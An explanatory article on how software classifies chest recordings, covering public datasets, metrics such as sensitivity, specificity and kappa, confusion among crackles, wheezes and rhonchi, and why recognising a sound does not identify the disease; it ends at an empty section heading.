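# Failure modes of automated lung and heart sound diagnosis

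## How software turns a chest recording into a diagnosis

Auscultation means listening to the sounds of the body, usually with a stethoscope. It is cheap, quick and still a common first check for a breathless child or a suspected heart defect. A digital stethoscope saves the sound as an audio file, which software can analyse for a crackle, a murmur or a suspected disease. Such software is useful because good listeners take years to train, disagree with one another, and are scarce in many places. But it also makes errors, in large part because different conditions can sound alike, rare diseases leave too few recordings to learn from, and noise can hide or imitate a sign of disease.

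### Normal and abnormal sounds

Breath sounds come from turbulent air. *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope*, a review, describes the sound over the windpipe as harsh and hollow, spanning about 100 to 5,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Air moving through the small airways and air sacs makes a softer sound of 100 to 1,000 Hz that lasts through breathing in and the early part of breathing out.

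Disease can add extra sounds, which clinicians call adventitious sounds. One type, the crackle, is short and explosive, typically lasting under 20 milliseconds (ms). Fine crackles last about 5 ms, have a frequency near 650 Hz, and occur in mid or late inhalation, as small airways pop open. Coarse crackles last about 15 ms, have a frequency near 350 Hz, occur mostly early in inhalation, and come from air bubbling through larger airways.

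A wheeze is a continuous, musical, high-pitched sound that comes from narrowed airways. A rhonchus is also continuous but low-pitched, and doctors associate it with mucus in the larger airways. It sounds like something between a wheeze and a coarse crackle. Wheezes and rhonchi both occur mostly while the patient breathes out.

The limits in these definitions vary between sources. Rocha, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *An Open Access Database for the Evaluation of Respiratory Sound Classification Algorithms*, use the common minimum of 100 ms for a wheeze. The review *Automatic adventitious respiratory sound analysis* sets a minimum of 250 ms for continuous sounds in general, but says that wheezes and rhonchi can be shorter. Pitch limits vary too. *Analysis of Respiratory Sounds* places rhonchi below 300 Hz, while the American Thoracic Society's limits, as StatPearls reports them, are 400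 Hz or more for "high" and 200 Hz or less for "low". By these limits, a steady 350 Hz tone is too high to be a rhonchus but still doesn't count as high-pitched.

The heart makes two normal sounds per cycle. The first comes from the mitral and tricuspid valves closing as the heart begins to contract, and the second comes from the aortic and pulmonary valves closing as it begins to relax. Systole runs from the first sound to the second, and diastole runs from the second sound to the next beat. A murmur is the sound of turbulent blood flow during either period, and its timing helps identify the cause. A narrowed aortic valve causes a harsh murmur in systole that grows louder and then fades, while a narrowed mitral valve causes a murmur in diastole. Murmurs also vary in length and pitch. Just over half of those catalogued in *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset* (Oliveira, Renna and colleagues, 2021)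 filled the whole of systole, and annotators rated nearly half as low-pitched. Most of the energy in a heart recording lies below 500 Hz.

### The public recordings

Software learns these sounds from labelled examples, and three public collections turn up again and again in the research.

The ICBHI 2017 dataset is named after the conference that ran a competition on it. It holds 920 recordings from 126 patients, divided into 6,898 breaths. *Improving Deep Learning-based Respiratory Sound Analysis with Frequency Selection and Attention Mechanism* (Fraihi, Karrakchou and Ghogho, 2025) counts 3,642 normal breaths, 1,864 with crackles, 886 with wheezes and 506 with both. Only one health professional annotated each recording, so there is no second set of labels to check the first against.

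*SPRSound* (2022) describes 2,683 recordings and 9,089 sound events from 292 children. According to IEEE DataPort's *Respiratory Sound Track Grand Challenge 2025*, the recordings all come from one Shanghai hospital, and the children were aged one month to 18 years. The labels are finer than ICBHI's, with seven categories that separate fine from coarse crackles and wheezes from rhonchi. The collection has since grown well beyond this size.

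CirCor, the heart collection, contains 5,282 recordings from 1,568 patients, mostly children, examined in two screening campaigns in northeast Brazil. Specialists heard a murmur in 305 patients and none in 1,144. The recordings from the other 119 were too poor for them to decide.

### From stethoscope to label

When a nurse holds a digital stethoscope to a patient's back, the sensor turns vibration into a voltage. It cannot pick up only the lungs, so the signal also contains speech, coughing, gut sounds, the heartbeat and the rub of the stethoscope on skin. Every later step has to work around this noise.

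A converter then samples the voltage thousands of times per second. Sampling can capture frequencies up to half the sampling rate, so 4,000 samples per second preserve everything below 2,000 Hz. Oliveira and colleagues consider 2,000 to 4,000 samples per second fully adequate for heart sounds. The ICBHI files range from 4,000 to 44,100 samples per second, so developers first convert them to a common rate.

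The software then filters the recording to reduce noise. One team in the ICBHI competition kept only frequencies from 120 to 1,800 Hz. This reduces low rumbles and high hiss, but it cannot remove noise in the same frequency range as lung sounds, such as speech and heart sounds. Fraihi and colleagues filtered more selectively by splitting the spectrum into 64 bands and repeatedly discarding those that contributed least to their model's decisions. With 48 bands left, the model's average of sensitivity and specificity (both explained below) on the four ICBHI labels rose modestly, from 58.1 to 60.2 percent.

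Next, the software cuts the recording into breaths or heartbeats. For the heart, this means locating the first and second heart sounds, because without them the software can't tell where in the cycle a murmur occurs. In CirCor, three algorithms proposed the boundaries and two cardiac physiologists corrected them. Breaths in the ICBHI lung recordings last 2.7 seconds on average but range from 0.2 to 16 seconds. A neural network usually needs inputs of one size, so developers repeat the short breaths and trim the long ones.

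How a recording is cut up can considerably affect a system's score. In the work of Rocha and colleagues, the best competition system averaged 52.5 percent when it judged whole breaths and 91.2 percent on the same recordings when people had already marked each crackle and wheeze. The easier version also had one fewer class, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a nurse's recording has no crackles marked, and a high score on pre-marked events doesn't measure how well a system finds them.

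Each piece then becomes a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Adaptive Angular Margin Learning for Respiratory Sound Classification*, use a typical method. They standardise every breath to 8 seconds, slide a 25 ms window along it in steps of 10 ms, and measure the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. This gives a grid of about 800 columns by 128 rows. A 5 ms crackle appears in perhaps three of those columns, and a 100 ms wheeze in a dozen.

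A neural network takes the grid as input. Usually it has already trained on a large library of general audio, and developers then train it further on chest recordings, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A class with few examples contributes little to the total error, so a network can do well in training while nearly ignoring that class. Simpler programs can have the same problem. The baseline in the ICBHI competition, a decision tree, recognised no wheezes because it sorted every breath into the two most common classes, normal and crackle.

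The trained network produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities the software assigns always add up to one across the classes on its list, so a recording of something not on the list, such as an unfamiliar disease or a slammed door, still gets a full set of probabilities. Conditions that sound alike get scores that are close together or high for the wrong condition. If two diseases produce the same sound in the chest, the recording doesn't contain the information needed to separate them, and a better network cannot restore it.

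Last, a threshold turns scores into a decision. In *Clinically Informed Acoustic-Aware Attribute Modeling for Respiratory Sound Classification*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) score crackles and wheezes separately and compare each score with its own threshold, instead of making the usual choice among four labels (normal, crackles, wheezes or both). Their system labels a breath "normal" if neither score passes its threshold and "both" if both do. Lowering a threshold catches more abnormal breaths but also raises more false alarms.

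### Flagging, naming the sound, naming the disease

Phrases like "AI detects lung disease from a stethoscope" conflate three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is flagging a sound as abnormal. Identifying the sound, for instance as a crackle or a wheeze, is harder. Identifying the disease behind it is harder still, since pneumonia and asthma are clinical diagnoses that doctors normally reach with much more than a stethoscope.

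On the ICBHI dataset, the system of Li and colleagues detected 68.9 percent of abnormal breaths when it only had to flag them, and correctly identified 50.4 percent when it had to name the abnormal sound. Some of that gap arises because the flagging version labeled breaths abnormal more readily, so it also correctly classified fewer normal breaths (74 percent against 80).

Akbasli and Serin (2026), in *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, ran all three tasks on the same 736 children from SPRSound. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For tasks with three classes, they averaged the AUC of each class against the rest. The AUC was 0.95 for flagging, 0.95 for naming the sound, and 0.58 for sorting the children's recordings into pneumonia,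 bronchial disease or neither. On that last task, the model was right 44 percent of the time, while always answering "pneumonia" would have been right 62 percent of the time.

The CirCor dataset labels murmurs and clinical outcomes separately. *Heart Murmur Detection from Phonocardiogram Recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that used the dataset. Entrants' software had to classify each patient's murmur as present, absent or unknown, and separately classify the clinical outcome as normal or abnormal. The paper's sample output gives one patient a 75 percent chance of a murmur and a 60 percent chance of an abnormal outcome. Real patients can also have a murmur and a normal outcome, since a healthy heart can produce a murmur.

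### Counting the errors

Akbasli and Serin's flagging results make a convenient worked example. Physicians had marked 3,297 of 19,693 sound events as abnormal, or 16.7 percent. Scaled down to 1,000 events and rounded, the results look like this:

| | Physicians: abnormal | Physicians: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software: abnormal** | 134 | 50 | 184 |
| **Software: normal** | 33 | 783 | 816 |
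| **Total** | 167 | 833 | 1,000 |

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a model's answers with the reference labels. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the software flags, here 134 of 167, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it labels normal, 783 of 833, or 0.94. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are abnormal, 134 of 184, or 0.73 (the exact counts give 0.72). Accuracy is less useful. The software is right in 917 of 1,000 cases, but labeling every case normal would be right in 833.

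With more classes, the matrix has more rows and columns. Kim and colleagues' model labeled 35 percent of breaths with a wheeze as "wheeze", 15 percent as "both", 3 percent as "crackle" and 46 percent as "normal". It therefore flagged about 53 percent of them as abnormal, but ICBHI's scoring rule counts only the 35 percent labeled "wheeze" as correct. On the four ICBHI labels, "sensitivity" means the share of abnormal breaths given exactly the right label, which is stricter than the usual medical meaning. Papers on ICBHI typically average this sensitivity with specificity and call the result the Score.

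A different weakness of AUC is that it does not depend on the threshold for flagging a patient. A system must also combine the scores from a patient's many breaths into one answer. Akbasli and Serin had planned to average each child's scores, giving more weight to confident ones. This average ranked children well, with an AUC of 0.87, but flagged only 28 percent of those with an abnormal sound, because most of their breaths were normal and diluted the abnormal ones. Flagging any child with at least two suspicious events, a rule they tried only afterwards, raised sensitivity from 0.28 to 0.79 but lowered specificity from 0.99 to 0.78.

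Positive predictive value depends on one more thing, the frequency of disease among the people tested. Bayes' rule gives the relation, and it is simplest in odds, where the odds of something with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

In the table, the odds that an event is abnormal before the software flags it are 167 to 833, or 0.20. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is 0.80/0.06, or about 13. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.7, which is again a probability of 0.73. If the same software is used in a population where only 10 percent of events are abnormal, the probability falls to about 0.60 (Akbasli and Serin get 0.58 from unrounded rates). At 1 percent it falls to 0.12, so roughly seven in eight flags are false.

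Sensitivity and specificity often change with the population, but the calculation assumes they are constant. In the same data, sensitivity was 0.89 for children under three and 0.65 for those aged six to eleven.

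## Why crackles, wheezes and rhonchi are confused with one another

Crackles, wheezes and rhonchi have separate definitions, but the sounds overlap. A rhonchus can have the same pitch as a wheeze and sound rough like coarse crackles. About one in six of the abnormal breaths in the ICBHI lung collection contains both crackles and wheezes, so a model can detect one sound correctly and still misclassify the breath. People confuse the sounds too, so the labels that developers use to train and test models are also uncertain.

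### Overlap in the chest

Wheezes and rhonchi differ mainly in pitch, with no natural gap between them. *Respiratory sound classification for crackles, wheezes, and rhonchi in the clinical field* (Kim, Hyon and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical rhonchus at about 150 Hz and wheezes at 100 to 5,000 Hz, with both lasting more than 80 ms. By those figures, a steady 150 Hz tone could be classified as either a wheeze or a rhonchus.

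Rhonchi resemble coarse crackles because mucus contributes to both. The same paper attributes coarse crackles to airways that open intermittently, and rhonchi to rupturing fluid films and vibrating airway walls. A single rupture makes a pop, and a quick series of pops can merge into a low rattle. Neither definition specifies how fast crackles must repeat to count as a rhonchus.

Crackles and wheezes are easier to tell apart because they differ in length, although their frequencies overlap. According to Rocha, Pessoa and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Classification of Adventitious Respiratory Sounds*, most of a crackle's energy lies between 60 and 1,200 Hz, and a wheeze typically lies between 100 and 1,000 Hz. A crackle lasts under 20 ms and a wheeze more than 100 ms.

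Breath sounds can also mask crackles. *Analysis of Respiratory Sounds* describes experiments that added simulated crackles to real breathing. Listeners missed more crackles in deep breaths than in shallow ones. They recognised fine crackles more easily, because the waveform of a fine crackle looks less like ordinary breath sound.

### A crackle on the spectrogram

Suppose a coarse crackle begins 100 ms into a breath and ends at 115 ms. With the usual 25 ms windows, one starting every 10 ms, four windows touch it:

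| Window | Crackle inside the window |
|---|---|
| 80–105 ms | 5 ms |
| 90–115 ms | 15 ms |
| 100–125 ms | 15 ms |
| 110–135 ms | 5 ms |

Windows usually fade out at both ends, so the ones starting at 80 and 110 ms capture very little of the crackle. It shows up clearly in two columns of the spectrogram, or in three if its timing relative to the windows is different. Even in the clearest columns, 10 of the 25 ms are ordinary breath sound.

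A shorter window would isolate the crackle better but measure pitch less precisely. A window can separate two tones only if their frequencies differ by at least roughly one divided by its length, which is 40 Hz for a 25 ms window and 200 Hz for a 5 ms window. The typical pitches of a rhonchus and a coarse crackle, 150 and 350 Hz, are 200 Hz apart, so a 5 ms window could barely separate them.

The network then has to find those few columns. An 8-second input has about 800 of them, so one crackle fills less than half a percent of the spectrogram, while a 500 ms wheeze fills about 6 percent. Some networks work in coarser units than columns. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas, 2026) uses the popular Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which cuts the spectrogram into patches 16 columns wide. Each patch spans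 about 160 ms, roughly ten times the length of the crackle.

Li and colleagues point out that averaging over the whole breath dilutes a crackle further. They therefore averaged only the five strongest moments for crackles and kept the ordinary average for wheezes. Together with the wheeze branch, this change raised the ICBHI Score from 63.5 to 64.3. The gain came from specificity, which rose from 76 to 83 percent, while sensitivity fell from 51 to 46 percent. Both percentages varied by about 3 points between training runs.

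By the same arithmetic, a breath with both sounds can be mistaken for a breath with only one. If it has a 500 ms wheeze and three crackles, the wheeze fills about 50 columns and the crackles fewer than ten, so the likely mistake is to label it "wheeze". If the wheeze is short and faint and there are many crackles, the likely mistake is to label it "crackle".

### Listeners disagree too

Hafke-Dys, Bręborowicz and colleagues (2019), in *The accuracy of lung auscultation in the practice of physicians*, asked 185 people, including 16 pulmonologists (lung specialists) and 68 medical students, to name 24 recorded lung sounds. The organisers chose clean recordings, and eight experienced doctors agreed on what each one contained. Participants could replay a sound as often as they liked and tick several names from a detailed list.

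According to the paper's results section, students were fully correct 14.4 percent of the time and pulmonologists 15.9 percent. Students were partly correct 24.1 percent of the time and pulmonologists 36.5 percent, meaning they ticked at least one right name along with wrong ones. Students missed every right name 61.5 percent of the time, and pulmonologists 47.7 percent. The paper's conclusion reports the partly correct percentages as the percentages of correct answers.

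Rhonchi were the most ambiguous class. When a recording contained rhonchi, participants ticked wheezes almost as often as rhonchi. They also often ticked rhonchi when the right answer was medium or coarse crackles. The most common mistake with coarse crackles was to tick another kind of crackle, and with wheezes it was to confuse those on breathing in with those on breathing out. Some of the errors came from the long list of names, which included finely distinguished terms such as "crepitus" and "medium crackles". Grouping the names into five broad classes improved the results significantly, but the error rate was still about 50 percent, or 30 percent for wheezes.

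Listeners do better when they only have to decide whether a sound is present, but they still disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most for rare sounds. In *Prevalence and clinical associations of wheezes and crackles in the general population*, a study from Tromsø, Norway, observers agreed 98.5 percent of the time on whether a recording had crackles during exhalation, but kappa was only 0.20. Nearly all the recordings lacked them, so chance alone would have produced about 98.1 percent agreement. For wheezes during exhalation, kappa was 0.56.

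Disagreement is easier to see where abnormal sounds are common. *Listening panel agreement and characteristics of lung sounds digitally recorded from children* describes how expert listeners judged recordings of 709 children in a pneumonia study. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half, was 0.41 for crackles and 0.45 for wheezes. A kappa of 0.41 on this scale means that two experts disagreed about crackles in roughly three children out of ten. Listeners who judged the same recording twice contradicted themselves 16 to 19 percent of the time.

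If two equally reliable listeners make independent mistakes and disagree 30 percent of the time about whether crackles are present, each is wrong about 18 percent of the time. A perfect crackle detector tested against one of them would appear to be right only about 82 percent of the time. The ICBHI recordings are different, so this figure may not apply to them. But each was labeled by only one annotator, so nobody can say how many of the apparent errors on ICBHI are really mistakes in the labels.

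Some of the disagreement comes from the limits of human hearing rather than from the recordings. In *The use of spectrograms improves the classification of wheezes and crackles*, 23 students classified sounds with and without spectrograms. With spectrograms, agreement among the students rose from a kappa of 0.22 to 0.40 for crackles, but only from 0.51 to 0.56 for wheezes.

### Which sounds models swap

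The 2021 hospital study by Kim and colleagues is a useful early test because it treated rhonchi as a separate class. It used 1,918 sounds from 871 people, labeled by three pulmonologists. One network separated normal from abnormal sounds and was right 86.5 percent of the time. Another sorted the abnormal sounds into three types:

| Sound | Recordings | Share the network recognised | Share of its answers that were right |
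|---|---|---|---|
| Crackles | 297 | 85% | 90% |
| Wheezes | 298 | 93% | 89% |
| Rhonchi | 101 | 71% | 68% |

The sorting network had only three possible answers, so it must have labeled the other 29 percent of rhonchi as crackles or wheezes. About one in three of its "rhonchus" answers was actually one of those sounds. The percentages do not show how the errors divided between crackles and wheezes. They also overstate the network's accuracy, because it received only abnormal sounds and so could not mistake a wheeze for a normal breath. The researchers also split the data at random, which may have put recordings of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

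Doctors had trouble with rhonchi in the same study. Interns identified 15 percent of them, residents 37 percent and fellows, the most experienced group, 82 percent. On average, the doctors and students identified 72 percent of crackles and 56 percent of wheezes, whereas Hafke-Dys and colleagues found wheezes the easiest to identify. The order of difficulty evidently depends partly on the recordings and the listeners.

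When a test includes normal breaths, the main difficulty becomes telling crackles from normal breathing. For *The unreliability of crackles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 11,532 recordings in a Taiwanese emergency department and trained networks on physicians' labels. When a physician and the networks disagreed about a recording, two more physicians listened to it. A majority vote gave 305 of these recordings a final label of normal, wheezing or crackles.

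On those 305 recordings, the main network had a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 95 percent for wheezes, compared with 80 and 66 percent for crackles. The physicians who had first labeled the recordings also had a lower specificity for crackles (57 percent) than for wheezes (96 percent). The published percentages imply that 116 of the recordings were normal. The network labeled about half of these as crackles, and the physicians about six in ten.

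These rates would be much lower on ordinary recordings, because the study picked out the doubtful ones. The comparison also favours the physicians somewhat, since the first physician's label counted as one of the three votes. But a shortage of examples cannot explain why the network recognised crackles less well than wheezes, because the archive had 978 recordings of crackles and only 277 of wheezing. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the sound of crackles, which is brief, irregular in loudness and easy to confuse with noise. Akbasli and Serin also found crackles the hardest pattern to recognise, with a sensitivity of 0.70.

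*Deep Learning-Based Classification of Common Lung Sounds via Auto-Detected Respiratory Cycles* reports a much higher accuracy, 97.3 percent, in separating fine crackles, coarse crackles, rhonchi and normal sounds. The classes did not include wheezes, so the model never had to distinguish wheezes from rhonchi, which listeners find difficult.

### Current scores on the ICBHI test

The official four-label ICBHI test has 2,756 breaths from patients not in the training set. *RespCCT and FreqCCT* (2026) cites published Scores that rose from 58.3 in 2022 to 66.6 in 2024. Progress has been slow since then. In a comparison by Kontogiannis and colleagues, a 2025 system by Dong and colleagues has the highest Score, 67.55, and most of the others scored between 61 and 66.

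Other 2026 results fall in the same range, although the methods differ. Kim, Toikkanen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ensemble Learning with Diverse Data Splits for Improved Respiratory Sound Classification*, trained five models and a sixth to combine their outputs. Jeong and Kim (2026), in *PC-MCL*, changed the training labels, as explained below. Shridhar, Toikkanen and Kim (2026), in *Lung-SRAD*, used a different type of network that they expected to preserve brief details better.

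| System | Specificity | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 85.99 | 49.11 | 67.55 |
| Kim and colleagues (ensemble) | 89.60 | 43.54 | 66.49 |
| Jeong and Kim | 79.04 | 51.71 | 65.37 |
| Li and colleagues | 80.25 | 50.35 | 65.30 |
| Shridhar and colleagues | 79.53 | 49.42 | 64.48 |

The leading system's Score of 67.55 is modest, because a program that labeled every breath normal would get 50. In a sample of 1,000 breaths with the same mix as the whole ICBHI collection, 528 would be normal and 472 abnormal. At its reported rates, the system would label 454 of the normal breaths correctly and raise false alarms on the other 74. It would label 232 of the abnormal breaths correctly and mislabel the other 240.

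The Score does not show how many of those 240 the system missed and how many it flagged as the wrong kind of abnormal sound. Shridhar and colleagues report enough to work this out for their own model. Its sensitivity is 49.4 percent when only the exact label counts and 65.6 percent when any abnormal label counts. Of every 100 abnormal breaths, it labels about 49 correctly, gives 16 the wrong abnormal label and labels 34 normal. It misses abnormal breaths about twice as often as it mislabels them. The leading system has no published sensitivity of the second kind, so its errors can't be divided this way.

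Papers do not always make clear which kind of sensitivity they report. *Geometry-Aware Optimization for Respiratory Sound Classification* (2025) describes the looser count as the official rule, so its sensitivity is not comparable with those in the table. Other papers use different test data. *RespFocus* (2026), for example, divides ICBHI differently and tests on only 426 breaths.

The average also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. The ensemble scores about one point higher than PC-MCL, although it labels fewer abnormal breaths correctly (44 against 52 percent). PC-MCL could be the better choice for screening, where a missed illness may do more harm than a repeat examination. Crackles make up 57 percent of the abnormal breaths in the collection and "both" only 16 percent, so a model that mislabeled every "both" breath would lose at most about 8 points of its Score.

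Small differences in rank mean little. When Li and colleagues trained their system five times from different random starting points, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for the Score and more than 3 points for sensitivity.

### How the comparison sounds change the result

The best system in the ICBHI competition reached 91.2 percent on crackles and wheezes that people had marked in advance. Rocha and colleagues later showed that much of this success came from the length of the clips. For comparison, researchers had cut examples of "other" sound at random from the recordings, in pieces exactly 50 or 150 ms long. Real crackles and wheezes vary in length, so a model could use length to tell them from the "other" clips.

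The best neural network in the later study classified 96.9 percent of these fixed-length pieces correctly. The researchers then tested the same trained network with "other" pieces whose lengths varied like those of real crackles and wheezes. Its accuracy fell to 61.5 percent because it recognised almost none of the "other" pieces. The competition system's accuracy fell from 91.2 to 63.3 percent.

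The networks had learned to recognise the length of the pieces. Each piece was centred in a 2-second input with silence on both sides, so its length was visible in the spectrogram. Pieces of exactly 50 or 150 ms were "other", and almost all the rest were crackles or wheezes. In a simpler test of crackles against "other", the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.507, close to chance.

When the researchers also varied the lengths in training, accuracy recovered to 81.8 percent. This is a fairer estimate of how well the network classified the sounds, though still only for events that people had marked in advance. The separate tests gave an AUC of 0.85 for crackles and 0.73 for wheezes. The wheeze result is surprisingly low for a sound that listeners often find easy. This may be partly because length helps define a wheeze, and the "other" pieces here were just as long. The network also had far fewer long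 pieces than short ones to learn from.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train the model to detect crackles and wheezes separately, as Li and colleagues do. A breath with both sounds then serves as a training example of each, instead of counting as a fourth kind of sound. Their system raised the ICBHI Score from 63.49 to 65.30, but other changes contributed to the gain. On the children's recordings in SPRSound, it raised the Score only from 88.38 to 88.54. Kim and colleagues found that breaths with both sounds make up 0.4 percent of that collection, so the new design had little to correct.

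Breaths with both sounds are also hard to label using separate questions, because the model must answer both correctly. If the model detects each sound in 70 percent of the breaths that contain it, and the misses are independent, it labels 49 percent of the breaths with both sounds correctly.

PC-MCL addresses a problem with joining two breaths into one training example. Developers join breaths so that a model learns to find intermittent abnormal sounds among normal breathing. With yes-or-no labels for crackle and wheeze, a normal breath is (0, 0) and a breath with crackles is (1, 0). Joined together they become (1, 0), the same label as two breaths with crackles. Because the label doesn't show that half of the example was normal, the model learns to report abnormal sounds too often.

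Jeong and Kim added a third label for "normal". A normal breath joined to one with crackles is labelled (1, 1, 0), while two breaths with crackles are labelled (0, 1, 0). They also trained the network to recognise whether both breaths came from the same patient, to help it separate signs of disease from the sound of an individual patient's chest. With two labels, the system had a specificity of 59 percent, a sensitivity of 62 percent and a Score of 60.42. With three, specificity rose to 79 percent, sensitivity fell to 52 percent and the Score rose to 65.37.

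This five-point gain overstates the effect of the third label alone. Without joined breaths, the three-label scheme slightly lowered the basic network's Score, from 62.82 to 62.10. Joining breaths under the two-label scheme raised the Score to 64.19, and adding the third label raised it only to 64.28. The patient-matching task supplied the rest of the gain. The third label mainly offsets the harm that joining breaths does under the two-label scheme. With joined breaths, the three-label system still classifies fewer abnormal breaths correctly than the two-label system.

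The simplest remedy is to merge the classes that people and models confuse. *Lungmix* (2025) combines fine and coarse crackles into "crackle", and puts rhonchi and stridor, a high-pitched sound from a narrowed throat or windpipe, under "wheeze". This lets researchers compare collections with different labels, since ICBHI has no class for rhonchi. Merging also removes the distinctions on which listeners agree least.

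But merging classes discards information that a doctor may need. Coughing often clears a rhonchus, whereas stridor can mean that a child has inhaled an object. Whether crackles are fine or coarse can help identify a lung disease. Hafke-Dys and colleagues recommend keeping four classes (fine crackles, coarse crackles, wheezes and rhonchi), even though their listeners had the most trouble with rhonchi. Merging also doesn't help with abnormal breaths that a model labels normal, which were about twice as common as misnamed ones in Shridhar and colleagues' results.

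## Why recognising a sound does not identify the disease

A program that recognised every crackle and wheeze perfectly would still often fail to name the disease, because many diseases produce the same sounds. Bayes' rule, which the first section applied to flagged events, also gives the odds between two diseases $A$ and $B$ after a recording $x$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

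The first fraction on the right compares how common the two diseases are among the patients examined. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how often each disease produces such a recording. If both produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the recording leaves the odds unchanged.

When two diseases produce indistinguishable recordings, a model trained on those recordings can learn only how common each disease is. Suppose this is true of pneumonia and heart failure, and a hospital sees three patients with pneumonia for every one with heart failure. The most accurate model labels every recording "pneumonia". It is right 75 percent of the time and misses every case of heart failure.

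Developers can make the model answer "heart failure" more often by penalising mistakes on the rarer disease more heavily, but it will give that answer equally often for patients with pneumonia and patients with heart failure. If it does so for half of all patients, it detects half of the heart failure cases, misses half of the pneumonia cases, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent. The original model would be right only 25 percent of the time in a heart clinic where the proportions of the two diseases are reversed.

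Diseases rarely overlap completely in the sounds they produce. How much a sound helps a doctor tell diseases apart depends on how far its likelihood ratio for those diseases is from 1.

### Diseases that share crackles and wheezes

Several diseases can cause crackles. Pneumonia fills part of the lung with infected fluid, heart failure makes fluid back up into the lungs, fibrosis stiffens the lungs with scar tissue, and bronchiectasis leaves widened airways full of mucus. People who feel well can have crackles too. According to the review *Chest auscultation*, a Norwegian population survey found crackles in 5 percent of people in their forties and 20 percent of those aged 70 or older.

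Flietstra, Markuzon and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Analysis of Crackles in Patients with Interstitial Pulmonary Fibrosis*, measured how similar the crackles are. They recorded 39 patients with fibrosis, 95 with heart failure and 123 with pneumonia, using a pad of microphones under the patient's back. These are the averages for crackles on breathing in:

| | Fibrosis | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
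|---|---|---|---|
| Crackles per breath | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Pitch | 416 Hz | 302 Hz | 284 Hz |
| Timing (1 = early, 2 = middle, 3 = late) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Spread to other microphones on the same side | 16% | 23% | 23% |

Fibrosis stands out in every row except timing. Heart failure and pneumonia are nearly identical, although they need different treatment.

Even rarer sounds can occur in several diseases. A squawk, for example, is a short wheeze accompanied by crackles. Empendium, an online medical textbook, associates it mostly with hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic inflammation of the lungs, but also with other scarring lung diseases, with bronchiectasis and with pneumonia.

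Asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking), bronchiolitis (a viral infection of infants' small airways) and acute bronchitis all cause wheezing, and some smokers wheeze without any other symptoms. *The diagnostic accuracy of lung auscultation in adult patients* (Arts, Lim and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of people with respiratory symptoms. A wheeze multiplied the odds of obstructive lung disease, the group that includes asthma and COPD, by 3.6. A wheeze is therefore useful evidence that the airways are narrowed, but the figure does not distinguish between the diseases in that group.

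### How much a crackle changes the odds

Suppose crackles occur in 81 percent of people with pneumonia and 28 percent of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.28, or about 2.9. In a group where 39 percent have pneumonia, the odds before listening are 0.64. A crackle raises the odds to 1.85, a probability of about 65 percent. In a group where 5 percent have pneumonia, the same crackle raises the probability to only about 13 percent.

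The absence of crackles has a likelihood ratio of 0.19/0.72, or 0.26, which lowers a probability of 39 percent to about 14 percent and one of 5 percent to about 1 percent.

The 39 percent is the share of patients with pneumonia in *Physiologically Informed Digital Auscultation for Pneumonia Detection in Long-term Care Residents* (Rasmussen, Zaslavsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of Japanese care-home residents. That paper also quotes the 81 and 28 percent, as the rates in "cases" and "controls". Those two figures come from *Automated Lung Sound Analysis in Patients With Pneumonia* (Murphy, Vyshedskiy and colleagues, 2004), which recorded 100 hospital patients with pneumonia and 100 people of similar age attending an annual check-up.

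The 28 percent figure is for people who were not acutely ill, whereas everyone in the care-home study had respiratory symptoms. The calculation above therefore combines a prior from one kind of population with a likelihood ratio from another. Murphy and colleagues say that their method's accuracy in distinguishing pneumonia from other illnesses is unknown.

A score combining crackles and rhonchi wrongly indicated pneumonia in nine of the 100 people at check-ups. Three of the nine had poor recordings, and the other six all had chronic lung or heart disease. This suggests that pneumonia would be harder to distinguish from those diseases.

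The pooled studies of Arts and colleagues give a more suitable ratio, because all their patients had symptoms. Doctors heard crackles in 35 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of those without, a ratio of 3.6 (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 6.1). This would raise a 39 percent probability of pneumonia to about 70 percent, slightly higher than in the first calculation. Hearing no crackles had a ratio of 0.72, which would lower the 39 percent only to about 32 percent. Doctors using ordinary stethoscopes missed crackles in most pneumonia patients, while Murphy's 14 microphones detected them in most.

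Even the better ratio mainly compares pneumonia with other causes of a cough. In separate studies of breathless patients, 64 percent of those with heart failure had crackles. The two groups of patients differ too much to compare directly, but the findings give no reason to think that a crackle favours pneumonia over heart failure.

### What timing, location and history add

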